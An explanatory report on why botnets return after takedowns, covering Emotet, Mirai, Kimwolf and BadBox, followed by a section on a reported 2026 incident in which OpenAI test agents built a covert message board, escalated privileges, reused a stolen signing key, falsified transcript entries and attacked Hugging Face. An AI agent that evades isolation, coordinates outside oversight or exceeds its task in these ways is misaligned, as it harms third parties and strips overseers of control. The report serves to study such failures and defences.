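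Emotet came back after an apparently complete clean-up, whereas the operation against Gameover Zeus had already succeeded when about two-thirds of its machines were still infected. Gameover Zeus could not spread without its operators, so once they lost contact with the infected machines, those machines could not infect others. The operators could have rebuilt, as Kelihos's did, but they never managed it on the same scale, and nobody knows for certain why. Bogachev's public indictment may have discouraged his partners.

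### How malware operations respond

In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) studied the aftermath of takedowns more systematically by tracking three operations that police had targeted in autumn 2015. They used records of 81.5 million downloads, sampled one day a week from 12 million Symantec customers between October 2015 and September 2016.

Dridex, which stole bank details, grew throughout a 60-day sinkhole operation and kept growing until the end of February. The sinkhole may have captured the servers that sent Dridex commands but missed those that delivered it to new victims. The operators probably also expected the action, because police had arrested one of them in August. Dorkbot, a worm that spread through USB drives and messages, briefly used fewer servers after police seized some of them, but its downloads hardly changed. Some Dorkbot files had no download address,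 which suggests that the worm was copying itself directly between disks, which a server seizure couldn't stop.

Upatre, a program that had installed Dyre on victims' machines, became less active for about five weeks after the arrests in Moscow. From mid-April it used newly generated Russian domains in place of email services, and many more kinds of malware began to install it. Ife and colleagues could not show that the takedowns caused any of these changes, because they had no comparable operations that police had left alone. Their data also count downloads, not infected machines. They cite a larger 2015 study by Edwards and others, which found that most takedowns had little effect on spam after six weeks and that the effects of seizing equipment lasted longest.

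A very similar figure came from a takedown of DDoS-for-hire sites, which let customers pay a few dollars to knock a victim offline with a flood of traffic. In December 2022, police seized the 48 largest, about half of those operating. Using four sets of attack data, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks. Attacks tend to dip around Christmas, so the police action may have caused only part of the fall.

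Twenty-five of the 48 seized sites came back, half of them within 19 hours. They attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than before, so other sites must have accounted for much of the recovery. Vu and colleagues found that small new services opened and that the two largest, which made up over half of self-reported attacks, survived. In May 2023 police seized 11 sites, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and the seizures had no significant effect on attacks.

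The populations in this section grew in different ways:

| Population | Did it copy itself? | How people restocked it | After the takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorkbot | Yes, through USB drives and messages | Installed it with other malware | Brief dip |
| Emotet | Partly, inside office networks | Email campaigns, later TrickBot | Absent for 291 days, then rebuilt |
| TrickBot | Partly, inside office networks | Installed it through Emotet and other malware | Active for 14 more months |
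| Dridex | Partly, onto shared drives | Email campaigns | Grew during the sinkhole |
| Kelihos.B | Mostly not | Spam and paid installation | New version in under a day |
| Gameover Zeus | No | Spam | New version stayed small |
| DDoS-for-hire sites | No | Opened new sites | Attacks recovered in about six weeks |

### Operation Endgame and Lumma

Police have since tried to target several parts of the criminal market at once. The first round of Operation Endgame, in May 2024, targeted IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader and Bumblebee, all of which criminals used to install other malware. Police took down more than 100 servers and made four arrests. Spamhaus' *Botnets disrupted worldwide...Operation Endgame is BACK!* (2025) dates the second round to May 23, 2025. That round took down about 300 more servers and led to 20 arrest warrants. A third round, in November 2025, took down over 1,000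 servers.

These official totals count what police seized but don't measure how much crime followed, and at least some of the targets returned. Bumblebee was spreading again by October 2024. The second round's targets included DanaBot, which reappeared after six months, and Qakbot, which police had already taken down in 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* reported that the Qakbot botnet included more than 700,000 computers and that its code was being deleted from them. New Qakbot emails appeared less than four months later.

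Lumma, a program that steals passwords, did not copy itself. Its developers rented it to other criminals, who found their own victims. In May 2025 Microsoft counted 394,000 infected Windows computers over two months. That month it worked with the US Justice Department and other partners to seize or block about 2,300 domains. By July, security companies were detecting Lumma at close to its earlier level. Its activity fell again that autumn after somebody published personal details of its alleged core members, and many customers switched to a competing program. The timing suggests that this exposure hurt Lumma more than the loss of its domains did, though its customers kept stealing passwords.

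### The case for repeated disruption

Defenders know that many botnets return, but they reasonably consider takedowns worthwhile because each one makes criminals lose time and money, gives investigators evidence, and can be repeated. Microsoft never expected to eliminate TrickBot in one operation, and it went back to court for further orders as new servers appeared. Its aim was to protect an election a few weeks away, and a short disruption may be enough for a goal with a deadline.

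Takedowns do hurt criminals. Of the 48 DDoS-for-hire sites in the first wave, 23 never returned, and one operator tried to sell the site's source code. On hacking forums, the belief that such services were legal had largely disappeared. Emotet's operators lost most of a year's income. But Boyarchuk and colleagues note that other malware distributors, including BazarLoader and IcedID, filled the gap, so Emotet's absence helped the public less than it hurt its operators.

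Seizures have also produced useful evidence. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* describes how a captured database identified SmokeLoader customers and led to arrests. Arrests can end a botnet that has survived takedowns, as Levashov's did with Kelihos. But they don't always end the threat, as Dyre's influence on TrickBot shows.

Repeated takedowns look less promising. If each wave against the DDoS-for-hire sites cut attacks by 30% for six weeks, and police acted every 20 weeks, as they did in 2022 and 2023, the average reduction would be only 9%. That assumes later waves work as well as the first, but the second had no measurable effect. The typical time from registering a new domain to getting the site back online fell from eight hours to two, which suggests that the operators had prepared. Vu and colleagues suggest that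 takedowns drive out the less committed operators and leave the determined ones, though they also allow that more waves might eventually disperse those too. Two waves are too few to decide between these possibilities.

The action against TrickBot was much closer to continuous removal, and it kept most known servers offline while it lasted. Repeated takedowns seem to work best at that pace, which takes a lot of work to maintain. The alternative is to use the pause after a takedown to make hosts harder to infect. Emotet was gone for 291 days, but Microsoft's block on macros took full effect eight months after Emotet returned. If the block had come first, the operators would have had to rebuild without their main way of infecting hosts.

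Only a small number of people could rebuild these botnets. An infected computer could not write a new kind of email, rent a server or make a deal with another gang. A capable AI agent might be able to do all three, and if so, any surviving copy could rebuild the population as Emotet's operators did.

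## Why devices cleaned of Mirai are infected again

Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016, infects home routers, cameras and video recorders. Any owner can remove it by restarting the device, for example by unplugging it. But the device still has its factory password, and the rest of the botnet keeps trying such passwords on every address it can reach, so it can infect the device again. Mirai's operators therefore did not need to find a new way onto each device they lost, as Emotet's operators did.

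### Factory passwords and a worm in memory

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes how Mirai spread, based on its published source code. Each infected device contacted random Internet addresses. When one offered a remote login, Mirai tried ten combinations from a list of 62 factory usernames and passwords. If only one combination on the list worked, Mirai had about a one in six chance of logging in. After a successful login, the operators' servers installed the malware.

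Mirai hid itself by deleting its own file and running only in memory, so it did not survive a restart. It also shut down the login service it had come through and stopped any rival malware it found. An infected device was therefore largely closed to other attackers until it restarted.

Mirai began spreading on August 1, 2016. It had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. Antonakakis and colleagues put its doubling time at about 75 minutes, compared with 37 for Code Red and nine for the Blaster worm of 2003. The 75-minute figure matches the average over those 20 hours, starting from a single device. Growth was much faster in the first minutes and slower afterwards.

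In September the number of infected devices levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000. Somebody published the source code at the end of that month, and rival operators soon ran their own versions. Researchers later found 33 unconnected groups of control servers. In late November a new version also used a flaw in the way Internet providers manage routers remotely, and the number of infected devices briefly reached 600,000.

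That peak did not last, probably because the German provider Deutsche Telekom quickly patched its customers' routers. By the end of February 2017, about 100,000 infected devices remained. A few networks accounted for much of the fall. On Telefónica Colombia's network, for example, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5%, which suggests that some providers had blocked or fixed them.

### Minutes to reinfection

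Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, measured how long a cleaned device stays clean. They took seven vulnerable devices with their factory settings, infected them with a captured copy of Mirai and restarted them, which stopped the malware every time. They then connected the devices directly to the Internet and waited. They repeated the test three times for each device.

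Six of the seven devices were reinfected. The average time to reinfection ranged from 1 minute 50 seconds for a router to 47 minutes for a network storage drive. The seventh, a camera, was still clean after 48 hours because it refused all logins for 30 minutes after a wrong password. At one guess every half hour, an attacker would need 31 hours to try all 62 login combinations, so this lockout slows infection without ruling it out.

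The six devices took about 21 minutes on average to become infected. If an owner restarted such a device every day, it would still be infected 98.5% of the time. Restarting it every hour would only reduce this to about 65%.

The basic model turns these times into a reproduction number. If a device stays infected for a time *T* and a clean one is taken after a time *τ*, then at the endemic level

*R*₀ = 1 + *T/τ*

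With daily restarts and a *τ* of 21 minutes, *R*₀ is about 69, and a perfect fix would have to reach 98.5% of devices. Both figures are upper-end estimates, because the test devices were fully exposed and any botnet using the same passwords could infect them.

### An experiment with an Internet provider

Çetin and colleagues also ran an experiment on home infections, which made up 87% of Mirai infections. They worked with a European Internet provider that had several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with infected devices to three groups.

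The provider put the first group in quarantine. These customers could reach only 41 approved websites, and trying to visit any other site led to a page that explained the infection and how to remove it. They could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about what they had done. The second group received the same advice by e-mail, and the third heard nothing for 14 days. The team counted a device as clean only if it also stayed out of the infection records for a further 21 days.

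| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| E-mail | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine reduced infections, but e-mail made no detectable difference. After two weeks, about three quarantined customers still had an infection, compared with 11 customers who had not been notified. The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

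Many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third of those in quarantine said they had run antivirus software on a PC, which can't remove malware from a camera. But around 40% of quarantined customers disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who got only an e-mail.

The provider could quarantine only the customers it knew were infected. It relied on daily reports from Shadowserver, a non-profit security organisation. These reports typically listed only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' own monitoring detected. Quarantine also cost the provider money, because about half of the quarantined customers phoned its help desk and a few threatened to leave. Providers have little reason to pay for this when most victims of Mirai's attacks are elsewhere.

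### Why so few home devices caught it again

Three-quarters of the customers who were not notified were clean after two weeks and stayed clean for three more weeks, although the laboratory times suggest that nearly every cleaned device should have been infected again within an hour. The provider had quarantined 97 customers earlier in the study, and only five reappeared in the infection records over the next five months.

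Restarts can explain why infections ended without notice. About 37% of the infections in the no-notice group appeared only once or twice and were gone within an hour. On the provider's business network, where more devices run all day, only 58% were clean after two weeks. But a restart doesn't change the password, so it can't explain why the devices stayed clean.

Deliberate repairs partly explain why devices stayed clean. Of 60 customers who remembered reading a notice, 22 said they had changed a password and 22 said they had disconnected a device. But most devices in the group that received no notice also stayed clean. Other malware that the monitoring could not recognise might have taken over some of them. Çetin and colleagues could not exclude this, but Mirai remained about as common as before, so it should have reinfected at least some of the devices that were still vulnerable.

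Differences in exposure may explain much of the rest. The laboratory devices were connected directly to the Internet, whereas most home devices sit behind a router and can be reached from outside only if the router lets the traffic through. Resetting the router can close that opening, and so can moving a storage drive back from a friend's house. The device keeps its factory password, but attackers can no longer try it. In the model's terms, the change accidentally immunises the device for as long as the opening stays closed.

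Çetin and colleagues considered several of these explanations and found none fully satisfactory. Their result still shows that a vulnerable device is not always available for infection, so the times measured in the laboratory don't apply to every device with a factory password.

### Worms sent to remove other worms

If a hostile worm can find a vulnerable device within minutes, a helpful one could find it just as fast and secure it. Programmers have tried this against Blaster and Mirai, and some plans for removing a rogue AI population rely on a similar idea.

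Blaster began infecting Windows computers on August 11, 2003, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in July. A week later another worm, Welchia, began spreading through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, installed Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and searched for others. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

There is no reliable count of how many computers Welchia patched. Its searches flooded networks with traffic, disrupted check-in at Air Canada, and slowed the US Navy's internal network. In September it disabled the State Department's visa screening system for several hours. The patches remained after Welchia deleted itself, so the computers it had patched stayed protected. But researchers at the University of Michigan still found Blaster active a year later.

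Welchia also came too late to prevent the outbreak. It appeared after seven days, but a worm that doubles every nine minutes can reach most of the exposed computers within hours. A counter-worm can only help with the clean-up unless it is ready before the worm it is meant to stop.

Hajime, discovered in October 2016, used the same factory passwords as Mirai to take over devices, then closed the routes that Mirai used. Its author left a message on the devices claiming to be securing some systems. The security company Kaspersky counted nearly 300,000 Hajime devices in April 2017. Later measurements of its peer-to-peer network found about 40,000 active at a time, with a peak of around 95,000. Both estimates are comparable with Mirai's numbers that spring, but nobody knows what share of all vulnerable devices they represent.

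Nobody has tied Hajime to an attack or to lasting damage, although its author could have sent the devices new code at any time. Its protection was temporary because Hajime, like Mirai, was stored only in memory. After a restart the device was vulnerable again, and the first worm to find it infected it.

The basic model can describe such a contest. Let *m* and *h* be the shares of devices that Mirai and Hajime hold, and *b*ₘ and *b*ₕ the rates at which they copy themselves. Suppose that restarts remove both at the same rate and that neither can take a device from the other. Then

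*d/dt* ln(*h/m*) = (*b*ₕ − *b*ₘ)(1 − *m* − *h*)

The faster worm gradually replaces the slower one. If Mirai's *R*₀ is 5, Hajime can eliminate it only by copying itself faster, and would then settle on more than 80% of devices, the critical coverage for a perfect patch. Unlike a patch, which stays in place, Hajime would have to keep copying itself for as long as Mirai might return. If Hajime's author shut it down, each device would become vulnerable to Mirai again when it restarted.

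BrickerBot, which the security company Radware found in the spring of 2017, logged in to devices with factory passwords and overwrote their storage so that they stopped working. It attacked from a limited set of machines and did not copy itself. Its author, known as Janit0r, claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices by the time he stopped that December. Nobody has confirmed the number, but BrickerBot did cause damage. Customers of Sierra Tel in California lost their Internet connections in April 2017, and Janit0r claimed responsibility for an attack on about 60,000 modems in India that July.

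A destroyed device can't be infected again, but its replacement may have the same weakness. BrickerBot destroyed devices, but its effect on Mirai is hard to detect. Çetin and colleagues found that Mirai infections stayed roughly level between mid-2017 and April 2018, a period that includes BrickerBot's last six months.

These cases give limited support to using one worm to fight another. A counter-worm can reach machines that nobody has listed, which are hard to reach through ordinary patching. But only Welchia left machines both working and protected, and it relied on a patch that Microsoft had already written. Many of Mirai's targets had no such patch, and some had passwords that their owners could not change. Even a worm written to help can overload a network by searching for machines to fix, as Welchia did.

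### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the next owners

Mirai's code is still in use. Aisuru, a botnet derived from it, appeared in 2024. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Aisuru's operators used it to start Kimwolf, which mainly infected Android TV boxes, in October 2025. According to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*, Kimwolf had about 800,000 devices by mid-October. By December the estimate was 1.8 million.

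Kimwolf could reach devices behind a home router through residential proxies, services that sell the use of other people's home connections. Many devices in these proxy networks ran software with a flaw that let a proxy customer take them over. If cleaned devices stayed safe from Mirai because they were behind routers, that protection does not work against Kimwolf, and the low reinfection rate of 2017 may no longer apply.

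Defenders first attacked the control servers. The network company Lumen blocked more than 550 of them in four months, but the operators restored service within hours. Briefly's *Kimwolf Botnet Hijacks 1.8 Million Android TVs, Launches Large-Scale DDoS Attacks* reports that somebody took down Kimwolf's control domains at least three times in December 2025. The operators then moved to a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, where no domain company can cancel a name.

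On March 19, 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, by seizing domains and servers. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) puts the botnets' combined size at more than three million devices. The announcement does not mention cleaning or patching any of them.

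Other botnets competed for the same hosts. Nokia's *DDoS in 2025* reports that rivals took over the freed devices within days of an earlier US takedown in August 2025. Something similar happened in 2026, when more than 20 smaller botnets replaced Kimwolf and together launched at least as many attacks a day, according to Nokia's *One year later* (2026). The number of devices in a typical attack fell from hundreds of thousands to between 20,000 and 30,000, so the operation did reduce the largest attacks.

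Nokia also reports that the number of devices taking part in attacks on any day rose from about one million to between eight and nine million. The increase covers a year that includes months before the takedown, and Nokia sells products for blocking such traffic. Separately, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, only 9% of Aisuru's reported control servers survived the operation, but four months later the number reported was more than double the level before it. Volunteers report these servers, so the doubling may partly reflect more people looking.

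It is less clear whether Kimwolf itself came back. Nokia describes it as inactive, while CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reported in August that it was running new code. *Kimwolf v7 Hides DDoS Traffic Behind Chrome Fingerprints and Ethereum* (Paganini, 2026) dates the discovery of that version to February 3, six weeks before the seizure, so the new code does not prove that the operators rebuilt afterwards. The answer may matter little to the owner of an infected TV box, because most of the devices remained infected and other groups had set up their own access to them.

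The number of infected devices also understates the problem. Nokia (2026) estimates that between 100 and 200 million devices are vulnerable to this kind of attack. Even if the authorities had immunised all three million devices in the four botnets, they would have covered only 1.5% to 3% of the vulnerable devices.

Some Internet providers now block infected devices from contacting their control servers. Nokia describes a Latin American provider whose outgoing attack traffic fell by about a terabit per second as soon as it began doing this on May 7, 2026. The devices stay infected, so the protection lasts only if the provider keeps its list of control servers up to date.

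### Boxes infected before sale

BadBox infects cheap Android TV boxes, tablets and phones, some of which are already infected when sold. CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026) reports that defenders cut more than 500,000 devices infected with the second version, BadBox 2.0, off from their control servers, and that Google removed 24 related apps from its store. Google later put the total at more than ten million infected devices by April 2025, so the defenders had cut off only about 5%.

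The security company HUMAN disclosed a third version on November 18, 2026. At its peak, it generated about 40 billion fraudulent ad requests a day, and it also rented out the owners' Internet connections. The security news site ThreatRoundup (2026) reports that one of the proxy services involved was a renamed service linked to BadBox 2.0. HUMAN has disrupted this version too, and expects the operators to adapt again.

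Arntz (2026), in *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals*, reports that in another case the manufacturer, Videostrong, planted a backdoor in more than 1.3 million boxes and sold criminals access to them. Google had certified Videostrong as an Android TV manufacturer, so avoiding unknown brands would not have protected every buyer. Security companies and Japan's National Police Agency disrupted the botnet in autumn 2026.

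Restarting a device that was sold with a backdoor doesn't clean it, and a factory reset restores the original software, including the backdoor. Owners usually can't write replacement software either. Censys notes that the software on these devices comes as a single package that only the manufacturer can change, and manufacturers stop issuing updates for old models. If the manufacturer planted the backdoor, owners can't rely on its updates to remove it.

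As with Emotet, a steady supply of newly infected machines can maintain the population without any copying. If each box stays in use for four years, sales of about 890 infected boxes a day would maintain a population of 1.3 million. If the police permanently disabled all of them in one day but sales continued at that rate, about 325,000 infected boxes would be in use a year later, even if none infected another. To prevent that, the authorities would have to stop the sales or make the supplier ship clean boxes.

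## The OpenAI agents that rebuilt their message board in 2026

In early July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt a server that its AI agents had been misusing during tests. Within three days, agents were misusing the new server too, and they later organised an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. New agents kept coming from OpenAI, not from agents copying themselves, just as new infected TV boxes kept coming from a supplier.

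Most of the public evidence comes from two reports published on August 26, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the second, two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They studied what the agents did between July 7 and July 13, but not OpenAI's repairs or the events of July 19, so the account of those comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

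### Notes in a package store

The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Some tasks needed extra software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes download it from Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's own network. Artifactory could reach the internet, and many agents shared the same login for it.

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get, so it saved a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Starting the next day, other agents found these notes and added their own, and Artifactory gradually became a message board. The agents did not need a security flaw to do this, because their shared login already let them save files. By May 26, agents could also make Artifactory fetch web pages for them, partly because of information on the board. A month later, agents in a cybersecurity test found a flaw that gave them administrator rights.

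OpenAI missed two early warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not learn how significant this was. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, and the outage led to a fuller investigation.

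### The repair of July 5 and 6

Responders found an unauthorised user account and add-on programs that agents had installed. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a clean replacement. It removed the shared login from new test runs, blocked the route to administrator rights and limited the requests agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory.

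The repair therefore cleaned the server and blocked one known route. It had some effect at first, as three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed on the afternoon of July 6.

The new server also held none of the old messages. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI cleared the board and believed it had fixed the problem, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the clearing as a side effect of the rebuild. The people in charge were responding to a break-in and did not realise how much the agents' communication had contributed to it, so they had little reason to look for other ways agents could leave messages.

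### A new board within a day of the restart

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7 and, according to METR, launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. The first runs that METR studied began at about 21:00 UTC. Three hours later, an agent reached an outside website through the rebuilt Artifactory, and by 16:01 the next afternoon agents were leaving messages again. Instead of writing in files, as they had on the old board, they wrote in the names of folders, which the new restrictions still let them create.

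Agents seem to have started the new board from scratch, since OpenAI told METR that the switch had erased every message on the old server. METR traced the main new board to a single agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task. It had concluded that the task was impossible, and when it noticed other agents using the same server, it put a request for help in a folder name. It did not know that others had started a smaller board, by a different method, about five hours earlier. So agents had come up with the idea at least twice in one day, apparently independently.

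Three hours after that first request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers could also use, but the agents ran it without some of the safeguards that customers get.

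Knowledge on the board could outlast the agent that found it. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent became one of the main organisers, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of the board's work assignments while it was active.

### What the repair left in the model and the tests

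OpenAI had trained the research model while the old board was in use. Training began on June 11, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), so the model's agents could read messages left by earlier models. OpenAI later reviewed the written reasoning of agents in one of the training runs behind the model. Serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, had become much more common during the run, as had attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems. Some of these attempts had earned rewards, which made the model more likely to repeat them.

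OpenAI thinks this training probably made it easier for agents to think of using Artifactory as a message board. If so, erasing the messages could not remove that tendency, because it was stored in the model's weights and was therefore present in every new run.

The tests also gave agents a reason to look for help. They came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and return a hidden code, called a flag. The set includes 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. These made up 22% of the exercises but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved exercise as a given solved one.

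Agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them reason, the more likely they were to find and join the board. When testing resumed on July 7, agents again received impossible exercises and large reasoning budgets.

### The attack on Hugging Face and its end

Within hours of finding one another, agents worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. In its technical report, OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The attack could not have helped in either case, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents obtained the flags.

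On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. By the next afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

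At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once. The attack's eleven most important coordinators were all gone by early that morning. METR could not find out why, but it suspects that an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this drop in the number of attackers, the largest of all, was probably not a response to it.

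On July 13, some of the remaining agents used a new flaw to regain administrator access to Artifactory and copied the secret key it uses to sign administrator passes.

Hugging Face ended the attack on its own systems the same day by cutting off the agents' access. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to shut the agents out of a customer's application they had been using as a base. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the flaws used in the attack, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

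Cutting off access worked even against agents that Hugging Face had not identified. Some agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working and decided to wait. But Hugging Face did not know where the agents came from and had no control over the board or the runs at OpenAI.

### A key left in storage

The board was still there after July 13. METR found that a later set of agents discovered it and adopted a message-signing method that the first group had developed.

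On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found old messages, as well as files that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory's storage that anyone on the network could read. The files contained the signing key and working code for using it, which the new agents used to make themselves an administrator pass. They did not have to find the flaw again, and no program from the first group had to still be running.

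This was a kind of reseeding, although it brought back information rather than a copy of an agent. On July 8, by contrast, agents had to find a new method themselves. Replacing the signing key would have made the files useless, but OpenAI did not know that anyone had taken it.

A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a storage service. One agent completed its assigned exercise three minutes before the shutdown began.

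OpenAI's second response was much broader than its first. In the early hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut the sandboxes' network access and then removed Artifactory from that research environment. It also asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, which was how OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible.

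Stopping the research model took longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with its family of models was shut down. Six days later they found another version still in light use and shut it down too.

| Date | What happened | What it removed | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 5–6 | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and blocked a flaw | Old messages, the shared login in new runs and one route to administrator rights | Other flaws, other ways to leave messages, the trained habit and the impossible exercises |
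| July 12 | Many runs stopped for an unknown reason | The attack's main coordinators | The board, its files and the remaining agents |
| July 13 | Hugging Face closed access | The agents' way into its systems | The agents at OpenAI and the stolen signing key |
| July 19–29 | OpenAI stopped the tests and the research model | The active runs, the board and the sandboxes' access to Artifactory | Stored model weights and other models that might behave in the same way |

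The first repair dealt with only some of the available routes. Willison (2026) reports that JFrog's release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight security flaws credited to OpenAI. The agents may not have used all of them, but METR found that agents could also leave messages in several other parts of Artifactory and in places outside it, including Hugging Face datasets. Although OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through Artifactory, closing that board alone would have left the agents with working alternatives.

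### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI now requires risky code to run in more strictly isolated virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls. It also requires automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. After one of the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI is also building a tool that can stop all runs of a given model or test at once.

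Other changes address the agents' behaviour. OpenAI is rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and training them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It also paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, on its newest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitors already knowing about this incident. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, as the June 27 alert showed. The new 30-minute rule is meant to prevent a repeat of that decision.

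In another test after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and software that it uses in ChatGPT. Their tendency to break into surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, but a company that launches agents in bulk may need a larger reduction.

Suppose a company runs 20,000 agents at a time and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting an unauthorised board. The chance that at least one starts a board is 86%. If safeguards make each agent a hundred times less likely to do this, the chance falls to about 2%. But after 35 such batches, there is about an even chance that at least one agent has started a board, which others may then find. These numbers are illustrative and assume that agents act independently. A company that keeps launching agents therefore needs a much lower failure rate per agent than one that runs a single batch.

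OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the "rogue model" had been "deactivated permanently", according to notes by a reporter in Congress that Zvi reproduced in *AI #179 Part 2*. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. The weights therefore still seem to exist, and could produce new agents if somebody ran them again.

Locking up one model was only a partial remedy, because the agents that broke in with the leftover key on July 19 ran on a different one. That model was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was preparing to release, and its different final training did not stop the agents from using the key.

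### Why the copying models do not fit

This incident can't test the formula for critical coverage, because OpenAI launched all the agents. The activity ended when OpenAI stopped the runs.

If OpenAI had stopped every agent on July 5 and then launched the same model on the same exercises, the new agents could still have started another board, much as Emotet's operators rebuilt their botnet after its removal.

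Agents that found the board did, however, often take up its projects and methods. OpenAI described one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted a message approving it. Epidemic models can describe unsafe strategies that pass between agents in this way. But METR's figures don't isolate the rate of spread, because OpenAI launched more agents on July 10 and 11 while the board was growing.

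The evidence has other weaknesses. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI models to analyse most of them. It caught several of the models' mistakes and expects it missed others. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases METR found were small experiments. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from METR's report, though METR says it disclosed any important omissions.

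Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. According to METR, the instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw. Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so misunderstanding the instructions is unlikely to explain most of what they did.

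### Failed isolation or a wider warning

The incident can be read as an ordinary computer security failure. OpenAI ran hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, on machines connected to a shared server that could reach the internet. It then failed to act on early warnings. Hugging Face was also unusually exposed. Martin Alderson, whose commentary Willison (2026) discusses, notes that the company has many systems that run untrusted models and code. On this reading, OpenAI mainly needed better isolation, because agents on machines with no route to the outside could not have attacked anyone.

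OpenAI accepts much of this criticism but also calls the incident a "warning shot". Its agents found previously unknown flaws and combined them, and a discovery by one agent was soon available to hundreds. That makes isolation harder to maintain, because a gap that one agent finds can let many others through.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in a personal assessment that this incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the known cases of AI cheating from six months earlier. She expects that within about six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group running inside an AI company, and that this group could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to find it. Platformer reports that her account was one of two that renewed debate about whether lawmakers should move faster to create ways to control the pace of AI development.

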